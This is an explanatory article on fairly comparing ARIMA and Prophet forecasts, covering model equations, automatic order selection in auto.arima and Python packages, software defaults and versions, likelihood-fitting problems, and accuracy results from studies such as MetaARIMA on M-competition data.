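# Comparing Forecasting Methods with ARIMA: Fairness, Model Specification and Reproducibility

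## What are ARIMA and Prophet, and what does a comparison between them measure?

Time-series forecasting estimates a quantity's future values from its past values. ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is a family of statistical models for doing this. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised it with a 1970 textbook, *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*. In *ARIMA processes*, Hyndman (2001) credits them with bringing together what a user needs to know to understand and apply the models. Sean Taylor and Benjamin Letham wrote Prophet, open-source forecasting software for Python and R, and their employer, Facebook, released it in February 2017 (Facebook, 2017). People who propose a new forecasting method usually report its errors next to ARIMA's, and Taylor and Letham did the same.

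For example, a shop has daily sales figures for the 1,096 days from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2025, and its owner wants forecasts for the next 90 days. Nobody can score those forecasts until the 90 days have passed, so an analyst who has to choose a method now must test the methods on past data. The analyst splits the record after 2 October 2025, which becomes the forecast origin, the last time point whose data a method may use. The 1,006 days up to and including the origin are the training data, from which each method estimates its coefficients. The 90 days from 3 October to 31 December are the test data, which the analyst withholds from the methods and uses to score their forecasts. The horizon is the number of steps beyond the origin that a forecast reaches, so 3 October is at horizon 1 and Christmas Day is at horizon 84. *Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017) reports that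 the usual horizons at Facebook were 30, 90, 180 or 365 days.

The seasonal naive forecast is a very simple baseline that repeats the value from the same season of the last cycle. In the textbook chapter *8 Low-hanging fruit*, for example, last Wednesday's observation is the forecast for next Wednesday. For the shop, the forecast for every Thursday up to the end of December, including Christmas Day, is the sales figure from 2 October.

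### ARIMA

An ARIMA forecast is a linear function of past observations. The autoregressive part makes each value depend on the p values before it. With one lag the equation is

y(t) = c + φ y(t−1) + e(t)

where y(t) is the sales figure on day t, c and φ are constants, and e(t) is a random error. Suppose c is 200 and φ is 0.6. After a day with 600 sales the forecast for the next day is 200 + 0.6 × 600 = 560, the one after that is 536, and later forecasts sink towards 500, the long-run average that these two constants imply.

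A pull towards a fixed average is wrong for a shop that is growing. The analyst removes it by differencing, which means modelling the day-to-day changes, y(t) − y(t−1), instead of the sales themselves. The order d is the number of rounds of differencing, and Hyndman notes that it is rarely more than 2. The program then turns the forecast changes back into forecast sales by adding up the changes from the last observed value. The textbook section *8.5 Non-seasonal ARIMA models* explains that this reverse step is the "integration" in the name.

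The remaining part, the "moving average", makes each value depend on the q most recent errors, the amounts by which the model's one-day-ahead forecasts missed. The name is confusing because it doesn't average sales. If Monday's sales were 60 above the forecast and the coefficient θ is 0.5, the model adds 30 to Tuesday's forecast. The correction reaches only q days past the origin, because the model treats future errors as zero.

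Statisticians write the whole model compactly with the backshift operator B, which moves a series back by one step, so that B y(t) = y(t−1) and (1 − B) y(t) is the first difference. ARIMA(p,d,q) is then

(1 − φ1 B − … − φp B^p) (1 − B)^d y(t) = c + (1 + θ1 B + … + θq B^q) e(t)

For ARIMA(1,1,1), multiplying out the brackets gives ordinary algebra:

y(t) = y(t−1) + c + φ [y(t−1) − y(t−2)] + θ e(t−1) + e(t)

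An ARIMA(1,1,1) model treats tomorrow's sales as the sum of today's sales, a constant c, φ times the latest change, θ times the latest forecast error, and a new, unpredictable error. Suppose the shop sells 520 on 1 October and 560 on 2 October, when the forecast was 540, and let c = 0, φ = 0.5 and θ = −0.3. The forecast for 3 October is 560 + 0.5 × 40 − 0.3 × 20 = 574. Each later forecast adds half the previous change, so the next is 581. The forecasts level off at 588 within two weeks and stay there until 31 December.

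With c set to 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the forecast eventually climbs by one sale a day and reaches about 677 on the last day of the test. Both models are ARIMA(1,1,1). In *Slides on ARIMA models*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, Nau writes that three numbers summarise a non-seasonal ARIMA model "(almost) completely". The constant is one of the things those numbers leave out.

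Neither version has any notion of a Saturday. Seasonal ARIMA adds the same three devices at the distance of a full cycle, with orders P, D and Q and a period m, which is 7 for a weekly pattern in daily data. The full equation is

(1 − φ1 B − … − φp B^p) (1 − Φ1 B^m − … − ΦP B^(Pm)) (1 − B)^d (1 − B^m)^D y(t) = c + (1 + θ1 B + … + θq B^q) (1 + Θ1 B^m + … + ΘQ B^(Qm)) e(t)

The factor (1 − B^7) subtracts last Friday's sales from this Friday's. Penn State's *4 Seasonal Models* calls the form multiplicative. With one ordinary and one seasonal autoregressive lag, sales depend on sales one day, seven days and eight days earlier, and the multiplication fixes the eight-day coefficient at −φΦ. The equation allows only one seasonal period, so a shop with a weekly and a yearly cycle needs something extra for the second, usually regressors, which are additional input series whose future values the analyst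 already knows.

ARIMA is a family that includes both very simple and elaborate models. If every order is zero except D = 1 and there is no constant, the model becomes y(t) = y(t−7) + e(t), whose forecast is the seasonal naive. The family also includes some forms of exponential smoothing, a group of methods that weight recent observations most heavily. The course text *13 ARIMA Models* notes that every fully additive version is equivalent to some ARIMA(p,d,q). A method that "beats ARIMA" may therefore have beaten anything from a forecast that repeats last week's sales to a carefully built seasonal model.

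### Prophet

Prophet takes the calendar as its main input. Taylor and Letham write the model as a sum:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε(t)

Here g(t) is the trend, s(t) the repeating seasonal patterns, h(t) the effect of holidays, and ε(t) a normally distributed error.

The usual trend is a straight line that may bend at certain dates, the changepoints. (There is also a version that levels off at a ceiling which the analyst supplies.) With b for the starting level, k for the initial slope and δj for the change of slope at changepoint sj, the trend is

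g(t) = b + k t + the sum of δj (t − sj) over all changepoints that have passed by time t

Each term starts from zero at its own changepoint, so the line bends without jumping. Without a constraint, a line with many possible bends would follow every small fluctuation in the sales. Taylor and Letham prevent this by placing a Laplace prior, a probability distribution with a sharp peak at zero, on the slope changes δj. In practice, fitting minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the δj divided by a setting τ. A small τ penalises bends heavily, and as τ approaches zero the trend becomes one straight line.

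Facebook's documentation page *trend changepoints* lists the defaults: 25 potential changepoints, evenly spread over the first 80% of the series, with τ at 0.05. Most of the 25 end up with slope changes near zero. On the shop's training data they would lie about 32 days apart, with the last in the middle of March 2025. Prophet would then fit a single slope to the remaining 200 days, so it could reflect a later change in trend only by changing the slope of that whole period. The forecast extends this last slope through the test period. To estimate the uncertainty, the software simulates future trend changes as frequent and as large as those in the past. This is a strong assumption, so Taylor and Letham do not expect the resulting intervals to have exact coverage.

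For the seasonal patterns Prophet uses Fourier terms, pairs of sine and cosine curves that together can approximate any smooth repeating shape. For a cycle of P days,

s(t) = the sum, for n = 1 to N, of an cos(2πnt/P) + bn sin(2πnt/P)

where an and bn are the coefficients of the nth pair. Taylor and Letham found that N = 10 for the yearly cycle (P = 365.25) and N = 3 for the weekly one (P = 7) suit most problems. A larger N lets the pattern change faster within the cycle and raises the risk of fitting noise. In its release announcement Facebook still described the weekly part as dummy variables, a separate on-off switch for each weekday. On daily data the two come to nearly the same thing, because three pairs of curves plus the level of the trend can trace any set of seven weekday values.

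Prophet models holidays separately from the yearly seasonal curve. The analyst supplies a list of holiday names and dates, past and future, and the model estimates one coefficient for each holiday, which it adds only on those dates. This helps with holidays like Black Friday, which falls on a different date each year, because a smooth yearly curve would spread its effect over nearby dates. The analyst can also include the days around a holiday, each with its own coefficient.

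This sum has no term for yesterday's sales or yesterday's error. Taylor and Letham call the approach "a curve-fitting exercise" and contrast it with models that account for dependence over time. Suppose a competitor closed in the middle of September and the shop has sold 60 more items a day ever since. An ARIMA model with d = 1 starts its forecast from the new level. Prophet starts from its fitted curve, which two weeks of higher sales have hardly moved, so its forecast will probably begin too low. If the extra sales came from a temporary street festival instead, Prophet has the advantage, because the ARIMA model carries much of the surge forward to December.

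In Taylor and Letham's own plots, automatic ARIMA made large trend errors when the trend changed close to the forecast origin, and one Prophet forecast missed a recent trend change altogether. Meta AI's *NeuralProphet* announcement lists autoregression, which Prophet lacks, among the later model's additions to the original components.

### What a results table compares

Taylor and Letham tested Prophet on one daily series, the number of events people created on Facebook. They used nine forecast origins, one per quarter after the first year, and measured the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual value. At horizons up to 180 days, Prophet with default settings had lower errors than four automatic procedures from an R package, including auto.arima, which fits a range of ARIMA models and selects the one with the best score.

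Taylor and Letham themselves report that the program's forecasts captured no seasonality, although the series had strong weekly and yearly cycles. They add in a footnote that ARIMA can include seasonal covariates, but that fitting then takes extremely long and requires expertise that many novices lack. Their chart therefore shows what an untrained analyst could expect from two pieces of software on this series, which was a sensible question at a company with few forecasting specialists. It provides very little evidence about ARIMA with weekly orders and a yearly pattern among its regressors, because they did not run such a model. Still, the missing seasonality cannot fully explain Prophet's lead, because another competitor, TBATS, included both cycles and also lost.

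A comparison between ARIMA and Prophet measures the error of whole procedures, each made up of a model, its settings, the software that fits it and the treatment of the data beforehand. "ARIMA" refers only to the model, and only loosely. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (Shapiro and Panvelwala, 2026) compares Prophet with several ARIMA variants, some with orders selected by a program, some with orders set by hand, and some seasonal. Each variant is a separate procedure with its own error.

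Two forecasting procedures can differ in how they handle data before any model is fitted. If a shop closes on Christmas Day, the analyst may record a zero, leave a gap or fill in a plausible number. Taylor and Letham list as one of Prophet's advantages that missing values don't need to be interpolated. An analyst who fills the gaps for ARIMA but leaves them for Prophet trains the two models on different data.

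The software matters even when copying a published equation, because notation differs between programs. SAS's *Notation for ARIMA Models* puts minus signs before the moving-average coefficients, while MathWorks' MATLAB documentation, *Create Seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA) Models*, uses plus signs. SAS also writes the constant as a mean, outside the autoregressive part. The second shop model above, with c = 0.5 and θ = −0.3, would have a mean of 1 and a θ of +0.3 in SAS's notation. Fitting routines differ as well. Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility in Forecasting Research*, describe two teams that applied the same smoothing method to the same series, one in MATLAB and one in Excel, and got different parameters from the two optimisers. Their results agreed exactly once they used identical parameters.

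"Prophet" is a more specific label than "ARIMA", but it does not identify which version of the software a study used. According to pepy.tech's *prophet* page, version 1.5.0 of the Python package, from October 2026, accounted for 22% of the last quarter's downloads, version 1.3.0 for 15.4% and version 1.4.0 for 12.5%. R users were further behind. In December 2025 the standard R archive still carried version 1.0, from March 2021 (Taylor and Letham, 2021), and Duong, Taylor and Letham (2026) published version 1.1.7 there the next month. Two versions may well give the same forecast for a particular series, but a reader can check that only if the study names the version.

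Boylan and colleagues distinguish two ways of checking a published result. Reproduction means obtaining the same numbers from the same data and methods. For example, a second analyst repeats the test on the shop's 1,096 figures and gets the same errors. Replication means reaching the same qualitative conclusion with the same methods on different data, for instance that Prophet also has the lower error at a shop in another town. Some authors swap the two terms. Boylan and colleagues treat reproduction as a precondition for replication, because failing to recover the original numbers implies that the methods were not fully described, and nobody can apply an incompletely described method to new data.

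## How are ARIMA orders chosen, and why can two programs disagree?

Before fitting a seasonal ARIMA model, the shop's analyst has to choose its six orders (p, d, q, P, D and Q) and decide whether to include a constant. Box and Jenkins described a way to do this by hand. Most analysts now use a program, and different programs follow different rules.

### The Box-Jenkins cycle

The manual procedure has three stages, which the analyst repeats until a model passes. The first stage is identification. The analyst differences the series until it looks stationary, meaning that its average and variability no longer change over time, and then uses two charts to suggest p and q. The autocorrelation chart shows how strongly each day's value correlates with the value one day earlier, two days earlier and so on. The partial autocorrelation chart shows each of these correlations after removing the effect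 of shorter lags. If the partial autocorrelations drop to near zero after lag 2 while the ordinary ones shrink gradually, the model probably needs two autoregressive lags. The reverse pattern suggests two moving-average terms.

The second stage is estimation. Software usually finds the coefficients by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. In the third stage, the analyst checks that the residuals, the model's one-day-ahead errors on the training data, look like random noise. If Saturday's residuals still correlate with those of the Saturday before, the model has missed part of the weekly pattern and the analyst goes back to the charts.

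Two competent analysts can make different choices at every stage. No real series is exactly stationary, so one of them may difference once and the other not at all. On the charts, about one lag in twenty crosses the usual 95% band by chance, so a chart of 40 lags will show two false spikes on average. If the series needs both autoregressive and moving-average terms, neither chart stops abruptly, and choosing p and q becomes trial and error. Several models may then pass the residual check.

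Wheeler and Ionides (2023), in *Likelihood Based Inference for ARMA Models*, work through such a case, using the level of Lake Michigan-Huron on the first day of each year from 1860 to 2014. They chose not to difference the series, to avoid over-differencing, and compared 16 models by AIC (explained below; lower is better). A model with two autoregressive lags and one moving-average term scored −38.4, and a model with a single autoregressive lag scored −38.0. For the larger model, the software printed a moving-average coefficient of 1.000 with a standard error of 0.024, which looks like overwhelming evidence for keeping the term. But when Wheeler and Ionides simulated 1,000 series from the one-lag model and fitted the larger model to them, many of the estimates also came out near 1. Despite the small printed standard error, they could not rule out that the lake level follows the one-lag model.

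### The Hyndman-Khandakar algorithm

Working by hand is also slow. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, point out that businesses commonly have over a thousand product lines to forecast every month, and perhaps nobody trained to do it. Their algorithm is the basis of auto.arima in R's forecast package. On the shop's data, with a weekly period of 7, it works like this:

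1. The program decides whether to take a seasonal difference, which sets D to 0 or 1. The 2008 version used the Canova-Hansen test, which asks whether the seasonal pattern changes enough over time to need one.
2. It then applies the KPSS test, whose starting assumption is that the series needs no (further) differencing. If the test rejects this, the program differences the series and tests again. The number of differences taken before the first non-rejection is d.
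3. With d and D fixed, it fits four models: (2,d,2)(1,D,1), (0,d,0)(0,D,0), (1,d,0)(1,D,0) and (0,d,1)(0,D,1). They include a constant if d + D is at most 1. The one with the lowest score becomes the current model.
4. It tries up to 17 neighbours of the current model. These change one of p, q, P and Q by one, change p and q together or P and Q together, or add or drop the constant. Any neighbour with a lower score becomes the new current model, and the program starts again from there.
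5. It stops when no neighbour scores lower.

Hyndman and Khandakar preferred the KPSS test because most other tests for differencing, such as Dickey-Fuller, start by assuming that the series needs it, which biases them towards too many differences. The program also rejects models whose coefficients are too close to values at which the model breaks down mathematically, and models that the fitting routine fails on. Hyndman and Khandakar reason that a model that is difficult to fit is probably not a good one for the data.

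Step 5 doesn't guarantee the lowest score overall, since a better model may be several steps away. With p and q up to 5 and P and Q up to 2, there are 324 combinations of orders for any given d and D, and the current program fits at most 94 models in a stepwise search. It is unclear how much accuracy this loses. Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026) note in *MetaARIMA* that the best of several hundred configurations is often indistinguishable in accuracy from several near-best ones.

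The program's source file, *R/newarima2.R*, recommends a full search to anyone who has only one series and some time to spare. By default, however, the full search considers only models in which p + q + P + Q is at most 5, which leaves 96 of the 324 combinations. The stepwise search does not have this limit. The first model it fits, (2,d,2)(1,D,1), is excluded from the full search because its orders add up to 6.

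### The score, and why it cannot choose d

The 2008 algorithm used AIC, and the current default is AICc, which adds a correction for short series:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here L is the maximised likelihood, k is the number of estimated parameters including the error variance, and n is the number of observations left after differencing. A better fit lowers the first term of the AIC, and each extra parameter raises the second.

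Differencing 36 monthly observations once leaves n = 35. An ARIMA(1,1,1) without a constant has k = 3. If its log L is −100, its AIC is 206 and its AICc is 206 + 24/31, or 206.8. An ARIMA(3,1,2) has k = 6. If it fits a little better, with log L = −96.8, its AIC is 205.6 and its AICc is 205.6 + 84/28, or 208.6. AIC therefore selects the larger model, while AICc selects the smaller one. On the shop's 1,006 days, the correction would be below 0.1 for either model, and the two criteria would almost always agree.

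Packages also count parameters differently. IMSL's *Automatic ARIMA selection* uses an equivalent AICc formula but sets k to p + q + 1 whether or not the model has a constant, whereas R adds one for the constant. AICc values from different packages therefore can't be used to compare models.

Neither criterion can be used to choose d or D, because differencing changes the data that the likelihood describes. With no differencing, the likelihood describes the shop's 1,006 sales figures. With d = 1 it describes 1,005 daily changes, and with D = 1 it describes 999 changes from the same day a week earlier. Hyndman and Khandakar also note that once a model includes differencing, the likelihood of the original series is not defined.

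Seasonal differencing can change the AIC substantially just by removing observations. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 40 sales. Each observation then adds about 10 to −2 log L, so a seasonal difference that removes seven observations lowers the AIC by about 70, even if the errors get no smaller. An extra coefficient adds a penalty of only 2. If the analyst records sales in thousands instead, each observation subtracts 3.6 from −2 log L and the same seasonal difference raises the AIC by about 25, so the choice of model could depend on the unit of measurement.

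R's basic arima function avoids this by treating the values before the start of the series as draws from a distribution with a very large variance. Hyndman and Khandakar report that choosing d and D by AIC this way tends to produce too many differences, which in their view harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals, though they cite one author who disagrees. Their program therefore uses tests to choose d and D and uses the score only for the rest.

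A plain grid search, which fits every combination of p, d and q and keeps the lowest AIC, does not account for the problem. The analyst can easily correct this by choosing d and D first and searching only over the other orders. Shapiro and Panvelwala's Prophet study also includes a grid search.

### Defaults in current software

The table below lists the defaults of four automatic programs. The defaults for R's auto.arima come from its source file, and those for fable, R's newer package, come from its documentation. For the Python programs, pmdarima's defaults come from sktime's *AutoARIMA*, a wrapper that passes them on to pmdarima, and StatsForecast's come from the reference pages of its developer, Nixtla.

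| Default | forecast (R) | fable (R) | pmdarima via sktime (Python) | StatsForecast (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest p, q / P, Q | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 |
| Highest d / D | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Highest p + q + P + Q | 5, full search only | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Criterion | AICc | AICc | AIC | AICc |
| Search | stepwise, up to 94 models | stepwise | stepwise | stepwise, up to 94 models |
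| Approximate likelihood during search | above 150 observations or period above 12 | same rule | no such setting | left unset |
| Choice of d | KPSS | KPSS | KPSS | KPSS |
| Choice of D | seasonal strength | seasonal strength | OCSB test | seasonal strength |
| Seasonal period | from the data object | from the data object | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | tried both ways if d + D ≤ 1 | same rule | included | allowed |

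The seasonal period probably causes the most trouble. A period of 1 means no seasonality. If the shop's analyst runs sktime's version on the daily sales with the default settings, they get a non-seasonal model, even though the "seasonal" setting is on. R takes the period from the data object, but a plain list of numbers also has a period of 1.

Giving R a yearly period instead would hardly help. The source file caps P and Q at the number of observations divided by three times the period, rounded down. For 1,006 days and a period of 365, the cap is zero, so R could account for seasonality only by taking a seasonal difference.

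The same cap rules out seasonal terms for monthly series shorter than three years, and with two years or less the program also sets D to 0. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, encountered this with StatsForecast when they simulated 400 strongly seasonal series of 24 months. They supplied the correct period, but the program didn't select a seasonal model for any of them. R's auto.arima almost never did either. Readers who see only "automatic ARIMA, period 12" in a methods section would not know that the program may have excluded seasonal terms.

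For longer series, the program saves time by using an approximation, conditional sum of squares, to estimate each candidate. This method takes the first few values as given and sets the unknown early errors to zero. The program ranks the candidates using these estimates and refits the best one by maximum likelihood, which changes the coefficients but normally not the orders. The approximation can affect which orders are selected. In one of fable's own automated tests, *tests/testthat/test-arima.R*, the exact search selects (0,1,1)(0,1,1) for monthly accidental deaths in the United States, while the approximate search selects (0,1,1)(1,1,0). The shop's series has more than 150 observations, so both R packages would use the approximation unless the analyst turned it off.

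When a candidate model fails to fit, auto.arima gives it an infinite score and continues without a message, while the sktime wrapper issues a warning by default. Python's general statistics library, statsmodels, only fits the models it is given, so anyone who writes a loop around it has to decide how to handle failed fits, along with everything else in the table. The usual shortcut is to skip any fit that raises an error, but the best model may be among those skipped, and the results won't show it.

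Such loops often mishandle the constant too. By default, statsmodels' ARIMA class includes a constant only when there is no differencing, so a loop that keeps the default never tries a model with d = 1 and steady growth, which a growing shop may well need. R's forecast and fable packages both try such models but report the constant differently: forecast gives the average daily change μ, while fable gives c = μ(1 − φ1 − … − φp). An analyst who copied the earlier shop model's c of 0.5 from fable into forecast as μ would halve the growth.

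Naming "auto.arima" without its version does not identify a procedure, because its defaults have changed. RDocumentation's *auto.arima* page for version 3.16 lists the defaults as AIC, the OCSB test and approximation for series of more than 100 observations. The first two are still the defaults in sktime's wrapper. According to the change log in CRAN's *forecast 9.0.2*, version 3.17 made AICc the default, 8.3 replaced the earlier test for D with seasonal strength, 8.5 changed the stepwise search, and 8.16 added the rule for series of two cycles or fewer. The log also records a bug in version 3.23 that made the program return ARIMA(0,0,0), a model with no dynamics, about half the time. The developers fixed it in July 2012. Any study that used version 3.23 as its benchmark was making a comparison with a very weak method, and readers could tell only if the study gave the version number.

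Software that calls another program's ARIMA can also set its own defaults. Unless the user changed the settings, an older release of AutoGluon, a Python library for automated machine learning, called StatsForecast's ARIMA with the approximation switched on and used only the last 2,500 time steps of each series.

### Different estimates for the same model

Two programs can disagree even when the orders are fixed. Newbold, Agiakloglou and Miller (1994), in *Adventures with ARIMA software*, fitted ARIMA models with several packages then on sale and found that important results could depend substantially on the choice of package. Computers and software have improved a great deal since, but Wheeler and Ionides found that fitting is still unreliable.

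They attribute this to the likelihood, which can have several peaks. R and statsmodels start from one set of coefficients, normally the conditional-sum-of-squares estimate, and climb to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. Wheeler and Ionides simulated 36,000 series from known models, gave R the correct p and q, and then repeated each fit from many random starting points. In at least 20.8% of cases, the repeated fits found a higher likelihood than R did. With 50 observations and p = q = 3, the share was 55.1%. These conditions were easy, since the data came from the model being fitted.

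The median shortfall was 0.66 in log L, or about 1.3 points of AIC. This is small, but the two best models for Lake Michigan-Huron were only 0.4 points apart, so errors of this size can change which orders a program selects. Sometimes the errors are visible in a table of AIC values. In the lake data, the AIC rose from −36.9 for ARMA(2,2) to −33.0 for ARMA(3,2). Adding one parameter can't raise the AIC by more than 2 if the software has found the maximum likelihood for both models, because the larger model can always set the extra coefficient to zero. When Wheeler and Ionides simulated the whole process of comparing 16 models, 45.6% of the resulting tables contained such a contradiction. auto.arima doesn't display this table by default, so its users would not notice.

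Agreement between programs is weak evidence that the fit is right. Wheeler and Ionides took 100 series on which R had failed to maximize the likelihood and fitted them in statsmodels, which reached roughly the same likelihoods as R. The repeated fits reached higher likelihoods than statsmodels on 97 of them. The study measured likelihoods and confidence intervals but not the effect on forecasts, and Wheeler and Ionides warn that a higher likelihood does not always mean a better model. For the lake, the improved fits did not change which model was selected.

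Ebrahim and colleagues refitted their simulated seasonal series with R's auto.arima and compared its forecasts with StatsForecast's using MASE, the mean absolute error divided by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data. On one set of 24-month series, R's MASE was 2.87 and StatsForecast's was 2.28, so R's was about a quarter higher even though both programs implement the same algorithm. On longer series, where both programs chose seasonal models, the results agreed closely. The exception was exponential smoothing, where StatsForecast had a MASE of 2.41 and R had 1.04 on one set of 96-month series. Ebrahim and colleagues found that this happened because StatsForecast's optimiser had settled on a seasonal smoothing parameter near zero, while R's had found a high one.

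## How much does the ARIMA specification change measured accuracy?

The effect of the ARIMA specification on measured accuracy depends on which settings differ and how far ahead the analyst forecasts. Two specifications can give almost the same forecast for the next day but very different forecasts for dates further ahead.

### Which settings matter at which horizon

The moving-average terms drop out of the equation after step q. From then on, the forecast ŷ(h) for step h follows

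(1 − φ1 B − … − φp B^p) (1 − B)^d ŷ(h) = c

The autoregressive factor adds terms that shrink geometrically, such as 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216. Differencing adds a level that never fades when d = 1, and a level and a slope when d = 2. The latest observations determine the level and slope. A constant adds a term proportional to h^d. According to *Constants and ARIMA models in R*, including a constant is the same as first subtracting the trend μt^d/d! from the series, where μ is the mean of the differenced series. Once the shrinking terms have died out, the shape of the forecast depends only on d and the constant.

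| d | Constant | Shape of the distant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | falls or rises to zero |
| 0 | yes | returns to the mean of the series |
| 1 | no | levels off near the last few values |
| 1 | yes | a straight line whose slope is the average past change |
| 2 | no | a straight line that continues the recent slope |
| 2 | yes | a parabola |

For example, suppose a series has just risen by 2 to 100, and the analyst fits an ARIMA(1,1,0) with φ = 0.3 and no constant. The model forecasts a further rise of 0.6, then 0.18, then 0.054. The rises keep shrinking and add up to 2 × 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.857, so the forecast settles near 100.86.

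Adding a drift, an average change of 0.5 per step, makes the forecast change at step h equal to 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3^h. At step 1 the forecast is 100.95 instead of 100.60, a difference of 0.35. At step 12 it is 106.64 instead of 100.86, a difference of almost 5.8, and the gap grows by 0.5 with each further step.

The next table adds a few other specifications for the same series.

| Specification | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 12 |
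|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(1,0,0), φ = 0.9, mean 90 | 99.00 | 97.29 | 92.82 |
| ARIMA(0,1,0), no constant | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), φ = 0.3, no constant | 100.60 | 100.83 | 100.86 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), φ = 0.6, no constant | 101.20 | 102.35 | 102.99 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), φ = 0.3, drift 0.5 | 100.95 | 102.13 | 106.64 |
| ARIMA(0,2,0), no constant | 102.00 | 106.00 | 124.00 |

The forecasts differ by up to 3 points at step 1 and 31 points at step 12. Doubling φ from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the distant forecast by about 2 points, but most of that increase appears by step 3. In general, p and q mainly affect the early steps, and d and the constant determine the distant ones.

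A model with d = 0 can be hard to tell from one with d = 1 over a short test, even though their forecasts have different shapes in the table. With φ = 0.99, the forecast from a model without differencing moves only 11% of the way to its mean in 12 steps and takes 69 steps to get halfway.

The seasonal orders also matter at long horizons. Suppose the shop sold 200 more items than average on Saturday 27 September, the last Saturday before the forecast origin. A model with D = 1 and no other terms repeats that surplus every Saturday until the end of December. A model with D = 0 and one seasonal autoregressive lag multiplies the surplus by Φ each week. If Φ is 0.6, the forecast surplus is 120 on 4 October, about 9 on 8 November and practically nothing at Christmas. If Φ is 0.95, it is still about 103 on 27 December. A non-seasonal model with a few ordinary lags loses the Saturday peak within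 days.

This explains why several non-seasonal orders can score almost alike on a stock price. Daily price changes are nearly uncorrelated, so the estimated coefficients are usually close to zero or cancel each other out. With φ = 0.05 and a last change of 2, the ARIMA(1,1,0) forecast settles at 100.11, against 100 for ARIMA(0,1,0). If the price typically moves by 1 or 2 a day, that difference is too small to notice in an average error, but a drift of only 0.05 a day moves the 90-day forecast by 4.5. Agreement between such orders shows only that p and q hardly matter for that price, not that ARIMA's specification is unimportant in general.

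Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, ran an automatic Box-Jenkins program on the 1,001 series of the M-Competition, a forecasting contest whose results appeared in 1982, and then changed one step at a time to test its effect. Removing the seasonal pattern before fitting ARIMA improved accuracy slightly but consistently, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Taking logarithms or powers of the data also helped a little, more so at longer horizons, but the improvement was significant only at horizon 18.

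Changing how the program handled the trend had a clearer effect. A straight trend line did slightly worse than differencing at short horizons and slightly better at long ones. Makridakis and Hibon then tried four ways of damping the trend, so that the forecast flattens out over time, and all four consistently beat differencing. They concluded that differencing, the "I" in ARIMA, was the main reason the Box-Jenkins method had lost to simpler methods in earlier tests. They also found that AR(1), AR(2) and ARMA(1,1) models could forecast better than the models the full procedure selected.

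### Four hundred ARIMA models per series

Cerqueira and colleagues measured the effect of the orders on a much larger scale. Their program, MetaARIMA, learns from past forecasting exercises which orders suit which kind of series. For monthly and quarterly data, they let p and q run from 0 to 4 and d, P, D and Q from 0 to 1, which gives 400 configurations. The models for yearly data have no seasonal orders, which leaves 50 configurations.

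They fitted all of these to 95,000 series from M4, a later competition in the same line. This produced about 30 million models. For each series, they recorded every configuration's MASE on withheld observations and marked the quarter with the lowest errors. They then trained a regression model to predict whether a configuration would fall in that quarter, using 42 features of the series, such as the strength of its seasonality.

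For a new series, MetaARIMA shortlists 25 configurations with high predicted scores, giving priority to ones whose past errors were not too similar. It fits them to a short recent stretch of the data, drops the half with the worse AICc, then doubles the length of the stretch and repeats until one configuration remains.

On the monthly series, ARIMA(1,1,1)(1,0,0) had the best average rank of the 400 configurations, followed by ARIMA(0,1,2)(1,0,0). Both difference the series once and include a seasonal lag. The worst was ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,0,0), which treats the series as noise around a fixed value. Models with more parameters tended to rank slightly better, but the largest ones did not rank best. Even the configurations with the best average ranks came near the bottom on some series, and some with poor average ranks came near the top. An analyst who copies the orders that ranked best on average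 may therefore still get a bad model for a particular series.

Cerqueira and colleagues tested MetaARIMA on 5,141 series from three other collections, M1 (the M-Competition's 1,001 series), M3 and a tourism forecasting competition. The horizon was 12 months, 8 quarters or 6 years. They compared it with four fixed ARIMA models, automatic ARIMA, the seasonal naive method, AutoETS and AutoTheta. AutoETS selects an exponential smoothing model, and AutoTheta selects a version of the Theta method, which combines a trend line with smoothing. The table below gives the average MASE, where lower is better. The scaling differs between monthly, quarterly and yearly data, so the figures are best compared within a row.

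| Data | MetaARIMA | Automatic ARIMA | AutoETS | AutoTheta | AR(1) | MA(1) | ARMA(1,1) | ARIMA(2,1,2) | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.52 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| M1 quarterly | 1.70 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 2.10 | 4.42 | 1.96 | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| M1 yearly | 3.82 | 3.79 | 3.96 | 3.66 | 5.30 | 9.55 | 4.63 | 4.29 | 4.89 |
| M3 monthly | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 2.19 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
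| M3 quarterly | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.69 | 3.70 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| M3 yearly | 3.09 | 3.13 | 2.70 | 2.61 | 3.38 | 7.56 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.17 |
| Tourism monthly | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.44 | 4.22 | 5.02 | 3.24 | 2.91 | 1.34 |
| Tourism quarterly | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 4.58 | 6.20 | 3.74 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| Tourism yearly | 3.48 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 3.45 | 4.13 | 8.12 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 3.79 |
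| Average rank | 2.00 | 3.22 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 8.00 | 9.00 | 6.22 | 5.67 | 6.00 |

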